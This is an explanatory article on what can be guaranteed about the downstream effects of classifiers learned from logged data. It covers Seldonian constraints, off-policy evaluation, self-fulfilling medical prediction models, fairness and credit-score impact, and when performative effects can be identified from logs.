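# Guaranteeing the Downstream Effects of Classifiers Learned from Logged Data

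## What is being guaranteed, and from what data?

A classifier is a computer program that uses recorded features to sort cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into likely or unlikely to repay. Developers train it on past cases whose correct category, or label, is known, and they usually judge it by how often it predicts the correct label for new cases. But institutions act on these predictions. If a bank refuses a loan because it expects a default, the refusal affects the applicant's life whether or not the prediction was correct. Some machine-learning researchers study what they can guarantee about such consequences before a new classifier is used, when the only evidence is a record of what happened under an older one.

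The question makes sense only if we distinguish the label a classifier predicts from the consequence of acting on that prediction. In the lending example from *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022), the label is whether an applicant repays, and the consequence is the applicant's savings rate two years after the bank's decision. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that ranks content by predicting which posts will keep a user on the site longest. The consequence is how often that user later interacts with extremist material. The paper also mentions hospitals, which predict who qualifies for high-risk care management and so affect how severe a patient's chronic illness becomes. The 2022 paper calls this kind of consequence "delayed impact", and the 2025 paper calls it "repercussion". A plainer name is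 downstream effect, written R, which means a measured consequence for a person after somebody acted on a prediction about them. Lower values of R are better.

A prediction affects people through a decision, which a person often makes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole framework on this separation between prediction and effect. It cites a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for jobseekers, which the caseworkers largely ignored. R therefore reflects how the institution uses a prediction in practice, and the institution may hardly use it at all.

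Sometimes the prediction changes the label too. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a lender trying to predict insolvency, who may prevent it by granting the loan or cause it by refusing. This influence of predictions on the outcomes they describe is called performativity, and it can be deliberate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help those students and make the prediction wrong.

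### A college with two types of student

In a hypothetical example, a college runs a classifier each September that flags some first-year students as at risk. Flagged students get weekly tutoring and the others get none. The label Y is whether a student fails the mid-term exam, which everyone takes before the tutoring begins. The downstream effect R is 1 if the student has dropped out by the end of the second year and 0 if not.

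There are two equally common types of student, and the recorded features are enough to tell them apart. Tutoring helps type A a great deal but hurts type B, perhaps because the sessions cut into the paid work that keeps those students enrolled. The college wants to replace its old classifier with a candidate that flags type A far more often and type B far less.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
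| Dropout rate if flagged | 10% | 40% |
| Dropout rate if not flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the old classifier flags | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the candidate flags | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dropout rate under the old classifier | 18% | 34% |
| Dropout rate under the candidate | 12% | 31% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Under the old classifier, for example, type A students drop out at a rate of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. Averaging over the two types gives an overall dropout rate of 26% for the old classifier and 21.5% for the candidate. Both flag half of all students, so the improvement requires no extra tutors and comes entirely from who gets the tutoring. For comparison, flagging nobody would give 30%, flagging everybody 25%, and flagging exactly the type A students 20%, which is the best any classifier can do from type alone.

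A college that had this table could work out the effect of any classifier on paper. Much of the earlier work on long-term effects supposes something close to that. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assume a function Δ(x) that gives the expected change in credit score for a borrower who starts at score x. The change in a group's average score is then a sum over scores. At each score one multiplies the share of the group found there, the chance that the bank lends at that score, and Δ(x). Their simple version is

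Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where ρ(x) is the chance of repayment, c₊ the points a borrower gains by repaying and c₋ the penalty for default. They are open about the weak spot: the usefulness of the whole approach for regulation depends on how accurate the outcome model is.

A real college does not start out knowing its Δ. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, November 2026) still describes a choice between knowing how decisions influence people and learning it by exploration, which means trying out decisions on them. The paper notes that exploration can be ethically troubling, as when a coin flip decides someone's bail. Another option is to use data to fit a model of how people react, which replaces the assumption that Δ is known with an estimate that may be wrong.

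Weber and colleagues propose an algorithm called THEIA that works from the log of the old classifier instead of the model. Researchers in web search and advertising had already spent years using the logs of one system to estimate how another would have performed, and Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, turned such estimates into a method for training new systems. In advertising, the measured consequence is the click, which the company wants to increase, whereas the college trains its classifier to predict exam failure and uses the measured consequence, dropout, to limit which classifiers it may use.

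### What the log holds

The college cannot see the dropout rates in the table. It has a log, which might begin like this:

| Student | Type, from features X | Failed mid-term, Y | Prediction | Propensity | Dropped out, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | flagged | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | A | no | not flagged | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | B | yes | flagged | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 | B | no | not flagged | 0.6 | 0 |

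For each student, the old classifier, written β, computes a probability and uses it to draw the prediction at random. The propensity is the probability with which β gave the student the prediction recorded in the log. Student 2 has propensity 0.4 because β leaves a type A student unflagged with probability 0.4. Weber and colleagues assume that β is known exactly, since the organisation that wants a better classifier also trained the old one. The candidate, written π, also assigns probabilities to predictions, and the college can compute them for any student without deploying π. The paper further assumes that the records are independent draws from a single population. The log is informative about next year's students only if they come from that population too.

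Swaminathan and Joachims identify two problems with such data. It is biased because it over-represents the predictions that the old system favoured. For example, about 60% of the type A records will show tutoring, whereas the candidate would predict tutoring for 90%. The data is also incomplete because it shows only the consequence of the prediction that was made.

Statisticians describe the missing part with potential outcomes. Each student has two, R(1), which is what happens if the college flags her, and R(0), which is what happens if it does not. The college observes only one of them. Student 1 got tutoring and stayed, but there is no record of whether she would have stayed without it. The 10% in the first table is the average of R(1) over all type A students, including those the old classifier did not flag. To learn that average from a log, the college has to use the students it flagged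 as stand-ins for those it did not, and this can go wrong in two main ways.

One is a lack of overlap. Wherever the candidate π gives a prediction for a person a probability above zero, the old classifier β must have done so too. The college meets this condition, since no propensity in its log is below 0.4. If the old classifier had never flagged type B students, the log would contain no tutored ones, and the college could not evaluate a candidate that flags even a tenth of them, however many records it had. It could still evaluate a candidate that also never flags them, because the condition concerns only predictions the candidate might make. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) calls the same condition common support and notes that most current estimators rely heavily on it. The condition is restrictive in practice. Liu and colleagues observe in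 their 2025 paper that institutions very often flag everyone above a cut-off score. A cut-off makes the chance of a flag 1 for some people and 0 for everyone else.

The other danger is hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor influenced both the prediction or decision and the outcome. Suppose an adviser had interviewed students and picked the ones who seemed keen for tutoring. Keen students drop out less anyway, so tutoring would look more effective in the log than it was. Liu and colleagues mention judges and care workers who go by a person's demeanour, which isn't recorded. Flagging students at random removes the problem if the probabilities depend only on recorded features, because no unrecorded factor can then have influenced the choice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the standard causal assumptions as true by construction when the designer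 of the logging system sets the probabilities. If an adviser overrides some flags afterwards, it is still fair to compare flagged with unflagged students of the same type, as long as the log keeps the original flag. But this comparison measures the effect of a flag, overrides included, rather than the effect of tutoring.

### The constraint and the guarantee

The college now has to say what it wants guaranteed. Weber and colleagues write the requirement as a function g that must come out at or below zero:

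g(π) = E[R(π)] − τ ≤ 0.

R(π) is the downstream effect for a person when π makes the predictions. E is the expected value, the average over the whole population and the classifier's random choices. Because R is 1 for a dropout and 0 otherwise, E[R(π)] is the dropout rate. The college chooses the threshold τ, the highest average effect it will accept. If it wants a dropout rate no higher than today's, it sets τ = 0.26. Then g is 0.215 − 0.26 = −0.045 for the candidate, which satisfies the constraint, and 0.30 − 0.26 = +0.04 for a classifier that flags nobody, which violates it.

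An overall average can improve while one group does worse. A classifier that flags everybody lowers overall dropout to 25%, which satisfies the overall constraint, but raises dropout for type B from 34% to 40%. The full form of the constraint therefore allows a condition c and averages only over people who meet it: g(π) = E[R(π) | c] − τ. The college can impose one constraint for each type, with thresholds of 0.18 and 0.34. The candidate satisfies both, with dropout rates of 12% and 31%, but flagging everybody violates the constraint for type B. Weber and colleagues do much the same in their experiments, setting each group's threshold at its average logged effect under the old classifier.

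With the table in hand, checking a constraint is subtraction. With only a log, the college can never be certain of the sign of g, because an unlucky sample can make a harmful classifier look safe. So the target is a statement about probability, in a form that comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

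D is the log, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the classifier the algorithm returns for that log. The failure tolerance δ is the largest probability of a broken constraint that the user will accept. Thomas and colleagues stress that D is the only source of randomness in the statement. Once the algorithm has returned a particular classifier, its g is a fixed number, either above zero or not. The randomness comes from which students happened to end up in the log, which flags they drew and how they fared. With δ = 0.05, if a hundred colleges exactly like this one each collected their own log and ran the algorithm, we would expect at most five to get a classifier that breaks the constraint. The formula is thus a requirement on the algorithm, which its designer has to meet before any user brings a log. Each constraint has its own δ, so two constraints at 5% each leave up to a 10% chance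 that at least one fails.

The 26% limits how many students drop out, while the 5% limits how often the procedure wrongly passes a classifier. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) makes the same distinction for computer systems in which at most 1% of requests may exceed a budget, where the 1% is chosen separately from the confidence level. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) applies the same form of guarantee to dialogue systems rather than classifiers. It requires a rule under which a new system that is no better than the deployed one goes live with probability at most δ.

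Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet such a requirement Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The log may be too small, or no acceptable classifier may exist, so a Seldonian algorithm must be able to return No Solution Found instead of a classifier. By convention this output has g = 0, so it never counts as a failure. Weber and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that an algorithm could meet the guarantee by always returning No Solution Found, so they also ask for consistency, meaning that if an acceptable classifier exists, the probability that the algorithm returns one approaches 1 as the log grows.

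No Solution Found means that the evidence did not reach the required confidence, not that the candidate is harmful. A good candidate can get this result as well as a bad one. The result can still have harmful consequences, whatever the convention about g. The college has to use some classifier in September, and if it falls back on the old one when the candidate was sound, it loses 45 more students in every thousand than it would have with the candidate.

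## Why do accuracy and fairness tests not settle a classifier's effects?

The college tests a classifier's accuracy on past students whose records it held back from training. The test uses only the features, the predictions and the mid-term results. It does not use dropout records, so the result is the same whether tutoring keeps students enrolled or leads them to drop out.

A more accurate classifier can even lead to more dropout. Suppose that 30% of type A students and 60% of type B students fail the mid-term. A classifier that flags exactly the type B students classifies 65% of all students correctly, the highest accuracy possible from type alone. But it gives tutoring to the students whom tutoring hurts and withholds it from those it helps, so 35% drop out, the worst rate possible. Flagging exactly the type A students classifies only 35% correctly but gives the lowest dropout rate, 20%.

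In medicine, models often predict the outcome that matters most to the patient, such as survival, and an accurate one can still do harm. So even if the college should predict dropout instead, that change alone would not rule out harm.

### A model that looks better as patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre wants to treat fewer people. It trains a model on its records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then treats only the patients with good predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the patients who have them lose the treatment. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.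 In the paper's formal version, slow-growing tumours do not respond at all, so the centre ends up treating only patients who do not benefit.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the results of the usual tests. Suppose there are equally many patients of each kind and the centre treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
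|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Survival predicted by the model | 60% | 40% |
| Radiotherapy after deployment | yes | no |
| Survival after deployment | 60% | 20% |

Overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Researchers usually judge such a model by its discrimination, or how well it ranks people, which they measure with the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show that with only two predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of deaths that had the lower one. When everyone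 got radiotherapy, both shares were 60%, so the AUC was 0.60. After deployment they are 75% and 67%, so the AUC rises to 0.71. The model looks better because the patients it ranked lower now survive even less often.

The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. It calls a model harmful for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. Under this definition of harm, withdrawing an effective treatment is always harmful, even if the hospital has run short of it or the side effects outweigh the benefit, because the definition includes only the outcome the model predicts.

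A model is certain to be self-fulfilling if the treatment raises the chance of the predicted outcome in every group. It is harmful if the new policy takes treatment away from a group that it helped, or gives it to a group that it hurts. So if a hospital has been treating everyone with something that works for everyone, and then uses predicted survival to decide who still gets it, the model will be both self-fulfilling and harmful. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on historical data, so a better validation study offers no protection. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling models in simulations without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

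Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on what the model predicts and on who got the treatment before. The paper works out all eight cases:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a high chance of a good outcome | everyone treated | harmful | beneficial |
| People with a high chance of a good outcome | nobody treated | beneficial | harmful |
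| People with a high chance of a bad outcome | everyone treated | beneficial | harmful |
| People with a high chance of a bad outcome | nobody treated | harmful | beneficial |

In each row, only one of the two groups changes treatment, so only its outcomes can change, and the AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens. In the radiotherapy example in the top row, the group with the poor outlook changed treatment, so a wider gap means that group's outcomes got worse. In the bottom row, a hospital starts treating high-risk patients whom it previously left untreated. If the treatment works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. By the usual standard the model has deteriorated, even though using it improved these patients' outcomes.

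### Calibration before and after

The other common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcomes. The proof rests on one equation, which holds for each group:

change in survival = change in the chance of treatment × effect of treatment.

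For fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × 20 points, or −20 points. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its prediction for a group equals both the group's old survival rate and its new one. The left side of the equation is therefore zero, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment made no difference.

The radiotherapy model fails this test because it predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But a beneficial model would also fail it. The direction of the error distinguishes the two, but checking it means comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment, with the old predictions used in place of the old outcomes, rather than testing accuracy.

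All these results come from a deliberately simple setting with one binary feature, a past policy that treated everyone or no one, and an unchanging mix of patients. They still refute the general rule that a model with a good AUC is safe to use, because one counterexample is enough. The table of eight cases is harder to generalize, because with more features, several groups can change treatment at once and their effects on the AUC may cancel. The paper recommends the table only for working out, after the fact, whether a model deployed without proper evaluation may have done harm.

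The proof of the calibration result relies on each group having its own prediction. Suppose two groups of patients share a prediction of 40%, and losing the treatment helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other. The model stays calibrated even though the policy has hurt one of the groups.

A constant past policy also means a lack of overlap. The centre had given every patient radiotherapy, so no measure computed from its records could have shown the effect of withdrawing it.

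### Asthma and pneumonia

In most real records, past treatment varied from patient to patient, and this variation can mislead in another way. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from a database covering 78 US hospitals. The aim was to find as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home. All eight methods did about equally well on the test cases. Among the roughly 30% of patients a model picked as most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

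*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method in the project learned a readable rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. The rule would do well on a test using held-back records from the same hospitals, since the asthmatics in those records got intensive care too. But a doctor who relied on it to send asthmatics home would take away the care that made them low-risk.

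The project decided against using neural networks on patients, even though on one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The networks had surely learned the asthma pattern, since the learned rules included it, and nobody could see what similar patterns the networks contained. Logistic regression had learned it too, but someone could find the weight on asthma and change it. Caruana and colleagues later trained a new readable model on the 14,199 patients, which had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared. Asthma again appeared protective in this model. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, for which they suspect the same cause.

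Changing the weight by hand corrects only an error that a doctor happens to recognise. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) points out that the model estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, while the doctor needs to know how they would do without it. Every patient in the database was an inpatient, so the records could not show this for asthmatics or for anyone else. Cooper and colleagues had themselves written that such predictions needed careful validation, preferably in randomised trials.

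### Fairness rules and credit scores

Fairness tests compare how a classifier's decisions fall on different groups. In their 2018 paper on lending, Liu and colleagues asked whether meeting such tests leaves the disadvantaged group better off. Their model has two groups of applicants, A and B, and A has the lower credit scores. The bank lends to everyone above a cut-off score, which may differ between the groups, and maximises profit within whatever fairness rule applies. Demographic parity requires the same lending rate in both groups, while equal opportunity requires the same rate only among applicants who would repay. Liu and colleagues used the model to work out how a single round of loans changes each group's mean score.

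The paper's main tool is the outcome curve, which plots the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that gets loans. The curve starts at zero and rises while the bank lends to the people most likely to repay. As the bank lends to people less likely to repay, the average borrower gains less. Past some point, new borrowers lose more from defaults than they gain from repaying, so the curve turns down and may cross zero. Lending beyond that crossing lowers the group's mean score, which the paper calls active harm. Relative harm means that the group's mean score ends up lower than it would have under a bank that only maximised profit.

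In the simulations, a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Without a fairness rule, it therefore lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise. A fairness rule can lead it to lend to people who are less likely to repay, which may include some whose scores are expected to fall.

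Two made-up groups of loan applicants illustrate this. In group A, 20% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 40% chance. In group B, 80% have a 90% chance and 20% have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay, and chooses at random among those with equal chances if it can't lend to them all.

| Rule | Group A's share of all applicants | Lending rate in A | Change in A's mean score |
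|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | any | 20% | +10.50 |
| Demographic parity | 30% | 50% | +12.75 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 80% | −5.25 |
| Equal opportunity | 30% | 50% | +12.75 |
| Equal opportunity | 10% | 85% | −8.40 |

When A is small, nearly all the profit comes from B, so the bank would rather make bad loans to A than give up good ones to B. When A is larger, those bad loans cost too much, and the bank meets the rule partly by lending less to B. Liu and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Under their conditions, either rule can increase lending to the disadvantaged group so much that it harms them if the group is small enough, and either can leave the group better off than profit maximisation would if its share of the population is in the right range. Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to A than it otherwise would, if the bank was already lending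 to a larger share of the would-be repayers in A than in B.

They then ran the model on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, but not when it lost ten times as much. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case.

But these conclusions depend on the score changes, which are assumptions. If a default costs 75 points instead of 150, the −5.25 in the table becomes +16.50, even though the same people get the same loans. A regulator who sees only lending and repayment rates cannot tell the two cases apart. The simulation is good evidence that a fairness rule can backfire, but it doesn't show whether a particular bank's rule does. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone with an accurate model of outcomes should use it to raise the group's scores directly,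 within a limit on lost profit.

Valdrighi and colleagues revisited the lending model in November 2026 and found a more hopeful result and a new reason to distrust accuracy. They define fairness as improving the position of the worse-off group. If lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them, on average, costing the bank less later than refusing them would, then a policy that gives fairness little or no weight is a mistake even for the bank. Some fairer policy does at least as well for both sides, and better for one of them, once people's scores have changed.

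But if the bank measures its losses by counting wrong predictions, it can also gain from defaults. An applicant at the break-even point is the hardest to classify. Suppose both kinds of error count equally, so that this point is a 50% chance of repaying. If a default leaves the applicant worse off, with only a 20% chance of repaying, the bank's predictions become more accurate, because it can refuse the next loan and be wrong 20% of the time instead of 50%.

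### Would monitoring and retraining catch the harm?

Monitoring a classifier after deployment and retraining it when its performance slips doesn't settle its effects if the monitoring measures only predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency already calls for monitoring after deployment, but mostly of predictive performance. The radiotherapy model would pass a check on its AUC, while a model that helped high-risk patients might fail the same check.

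A poor accuracy result is therefore hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, found that it missed 67% of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. The model may work badly in new hospitals, or staff may have acted on the alerts and prevented some of what it predicted. Nothing in particular suggests that the second explanation is right for Epic's model, but the accuracy figures alone cannot rule it out.

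Retraining can make the mistake harder to detect. If the cancer centre retrains on its new records, the model will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours instead of 40%. That is still below the cut-off, so the same patients go without radiotherapy. The retrained model is perfectly calibrated and will remain so because the policy no longer changes. The new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so further retraining on them cannot reveal the mistake.

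*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If the model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients, their survival may worsen because they no longer get ECMO. Meanwhile, ECMO might improve enough to save some of them, and the hospital would not notice.

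Even when a prediction does not change the outcome, it can hide what would have happened without it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, the patient might have died anyway. Both kinds of prophecy make it harder to learn from the record, because either way it shows a correct prediction followed by a death.

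*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves the model less data to learn from, as the paper acknowledges, and if the hospital always follows the model, there may be no recent data left for the relevant patients. The paper also suggests using cases in which doctors treated a patient despite a predicted poor outcome. Those cases contain the missing information, but the doctors may have acted on hopeful signs that nobody recorded, which would be hidden confounding.

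Monitoring the outcomes themselves is better. If the cancer centre compared survival among patients with fast-growing tumours before and after deployment, it would see the drop from 40% to 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that this may catch harmful models, but they warn that other policies may have changed at the same time, or survival may already have been changing. They prefer trials that randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model. Outcome monitoring is also slow. The college learns about dropout only at the end of a student's second year, and by then the classifier has been used on a second intake.

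### Judging the tool as an intervention

Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper mainly argues for evaluating a prediction tool as one would a new dror social programme, instead of by its accuracy. An institution that introduces a prediction tool changes how it makes decisions, so the evaluation should measure how that change affects people's lives, compared with what the institution would otherwise have done. The alternative is often a manual rule or a caseworker's judgement, which may be worse or better than the tool. The institution could also spend the money on more places in the programme instead of on a better way to ration the existing ones. The paper mentions Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, where an observational study suggested little or no effect on students.

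Valdrighi and colleagues apply the same principle to lending by judging each policy on the population it produces rather than the one that existed before. They can do this only because they assume how loans change scores.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend building models that predict a patient's outcome both with and without the treatment, instead of the outcome under whatever care was usual in the past. Such a model could have shown the cancer centre that patients with fast-growing tumours would be harmed most by going without treatment. But the centre would have needed outside data to build it, since its own records covered only treated patients. The paper names two possible sources, large randomised trials and observational records in which no unrecorded factor influenced who got treated.

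## When can logged data reveal what a prediction causes?

The cancer centre's records could not show how patients fare without radiotherapy, because every patient had received it, and more records of the same kind would not have helped. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. An effect is identifiable if a large enough sample, together with the stated assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when the effect of a prediction is identifiable from records of people who received one. It generally is not if the model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, but the paper identifies several ways around this problem.

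### Two routes from features to outcome

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. One arrow runs from a person's features to the prediction, because the model computes the prediction from them. Another runs from the prediction to the outcome, because somebody acts on the prediction. A third runs directly from the features to the outcome and represents everything about the person that would affect the outcome whatever the prediction was. In the college, a student's type affects dropout directly and also affects the chance of being flagged and therefore tutored. The paper mostly discusses outcomes that the model itself predicts, but the reasoning also works for a separate downstream effect such as dropout.

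The aim is to learn the function

m(x, ŷ) = E[R | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average downstream effect for people with features x if somebody sets their prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. For the college, m consists of four dropout rates, for flagged and unflagged students of each type. Anyone who knows m can evaluate a new model without deploying it, by putting the new model's predictions into the function.

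The graph leaves out some effects that can occur in practice. It has no arrow from predictions back to features, so it assumes that people do not change their features in response to the model. It also assumes that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that car navigation breaks this second assumption, because a driver's travel time depends on the routes other drivers were told to take. Such spillovers don't always invalidate the analysis. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a case in which neighbours influence each other and also receive the same predictions. The log of a full deployment then includes the neighbours' influence, which an experiment that changed one person's prediction at a time would miss.

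Now imagine an analyst who ignores the effect of predictions and simply learns to forecast outcomes from features. Let the outcome be

R = b(x) + αŷ + noise,

where b(x) is the direct influence of the features, α is the strength of the prediction's effect, and the noise averages zero. While the old model f₀ is in use, the best possible forecast is b(x) + αf₀(x). Once a new model f₁ replaces it, the average outcome becomes b(x) + αf₁(x). The old forecast is now off by α(f₁(x) − f₀(x)), so if the analyst measures loss by squared error,

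extra loss = α² × E[(f₁(X) − f₀(X))²].

For other loss functions whose curvature stays within set limits, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that are fixed multiples of the same quantity.

Suppose a lender charges riskier applicants more interest, and every 10 points of predicted risk add 5 points to the real chance of default, so α is 0.5. If the new model's predictions typically differ from the old one's by 20 points, the old forecasts will typically miss by 10 points. The extra loss is 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01, and it quadruples if the difference between the models doubles. It disappears only if predictions have no effect or the two models agree about everyone. They may agree because the lender has retrained until the model stopped changing, but *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares this situation to an echo chamber, because the data the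 model produces never contradict it.

Features and outcomes alone may not reveal whether a treatment helps or harms. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), a patient's expected outcome is x + eA, and higher is better. We can read A as the dose relative to a standard level and e as the effect of one unit. Suppose doctors gave one unit more than the standard on average, and each unit adds a point. The best forecast from features is then x + 1. The best forecast is the same if they gave one unit less on average and each unit takes a point away. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases, although the treatment helps in the first and harms in the second. Someone who knows the average past dose can tell the two cases apart.

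### A rule that never varies

So the analyst needs a record of the predictions too. With a deterministic model even that is not enough, and the proof takes only a few lines. Define a rival to the true function m:

h(x, ŷ) = m(x, f₀(x)).

The rival function h replaces the prediction ŷ with the one the old model would have made. In the log these two predictions are the same, so h fits every record exactly as well as the true function m. But if predictions have any effect on outcomes, some new model will change people's outcomes by giving them different predictions. In that case m gives the new outcomes, while h still gives the old ones. The log therefore can't be used to tell m from h, however many records it contains.

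Suppose the college had flagged every type A student and no type B student. Its log would contain two dropout rates, 10% for type A with tutoring and 30% for type B without it. This table compares the college's actual situation with two others that would produce the same log.

| | Actual situation | Tutoring has no effect | Tutoring helps both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, flagged (in the log) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
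| Type A, not flagged | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Type B, flagged | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Type B, not flagged (in the log) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Overall dropout under the current rule | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall dropout if everyone is flagged | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Overall dropout if nobody is flagged | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The middle column is the rival function h. A college with this log cannot tell whether tutoring everyone would raise dropout by five points, halve it or leave it unchanged. Averaged over all students, tutoring actually lowers dropout by 5 points. Comparing flagged with unflagged students gives an estimate of 20 points because it compares type A students with type B students. Flagging exactly the type A students is the best possible rule based on type alone, but a college that follows it strictly collects no evidence that it is the best.

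### Adding chance

The college's original log does not have this problem, because the old classifier flagged students of each type partly at random. Comparing flagged with unflagged students of the same type gives m directly.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this works for any new model that meets the overlap condition. They call the condition output overlap, and their version also covers numerical predictions. How far a new model can depart from the old one therefore depends on the kind of randomness. If the noise can take any value, the effects of every new model are identifiable, but if it is at most five points either way, only the effects of models whose predictions stay within five points of the old ones are. Some organisations already add noise for differential privacy, a technique for releasing results without exposing any individual's data.

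Identification is defined for unlimited data, so an effect can be identified and still be estimated imprecisely from a real log. Importance weighting estimates a candidate classifier's effects from a randomised log by giving more weight to records whose logged prediction the candidate would make more often than the old classifier did.

Random predictions have real consequences. A lender would have to set interest rates partly by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents. Companies may also not want to make their product worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used a milder form of randomisation in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They tested whether a better score from a prediction model makes admissions officers more likely to admit an applicant, but they considered it unethical to give some applicants deliberately worse scores. So they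 trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data. The two models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective US university, the officers saw one model's score, chosen at random, and no applicant got a score from a model known to be inferior. On average, the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to the chance of admission.

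This design reveals only the effect of switching an applicant between the two models' scores. It cannot show what the officers would do with any other score.

Randomness elsewhere may also be useful. If predictions affect people only through a later decision, such as whether to grant a loan, randomness in that decision is enough. Noise in the features can help too. Two equally able students may get different test scores, and so different predictions, because one of them had a bad day. But to use this variation, the analyst has to know something about how noisy the test is.

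### Predictions more complicated than the world

Logged data can also reveal the effects of a deterministic model's predictions if the predictions depend on the features in a more complicated way than the features directly influence the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a linear outcome and a quadratic prediction.

The true relationship is R = 2x + 3ŷ. The analyst doesn't know the 2 or the 3, only that both effects are linear, so she fits R = ax + bŷ. If the old model predicted ŷ = x, every record satisfies R = 5x. The values a = 2 and b = 3 fit, but so do a = 5 and b = 0, which would mean that predictions have no effect. Now suppose the old model predicted ŷ = x + x². The records then satisfy

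R = 2x + 3(x + x²) = 5x + 3x²,

and the analyst's formula becomes

R = ax + b(x + x²) = (a + b)x + bx².

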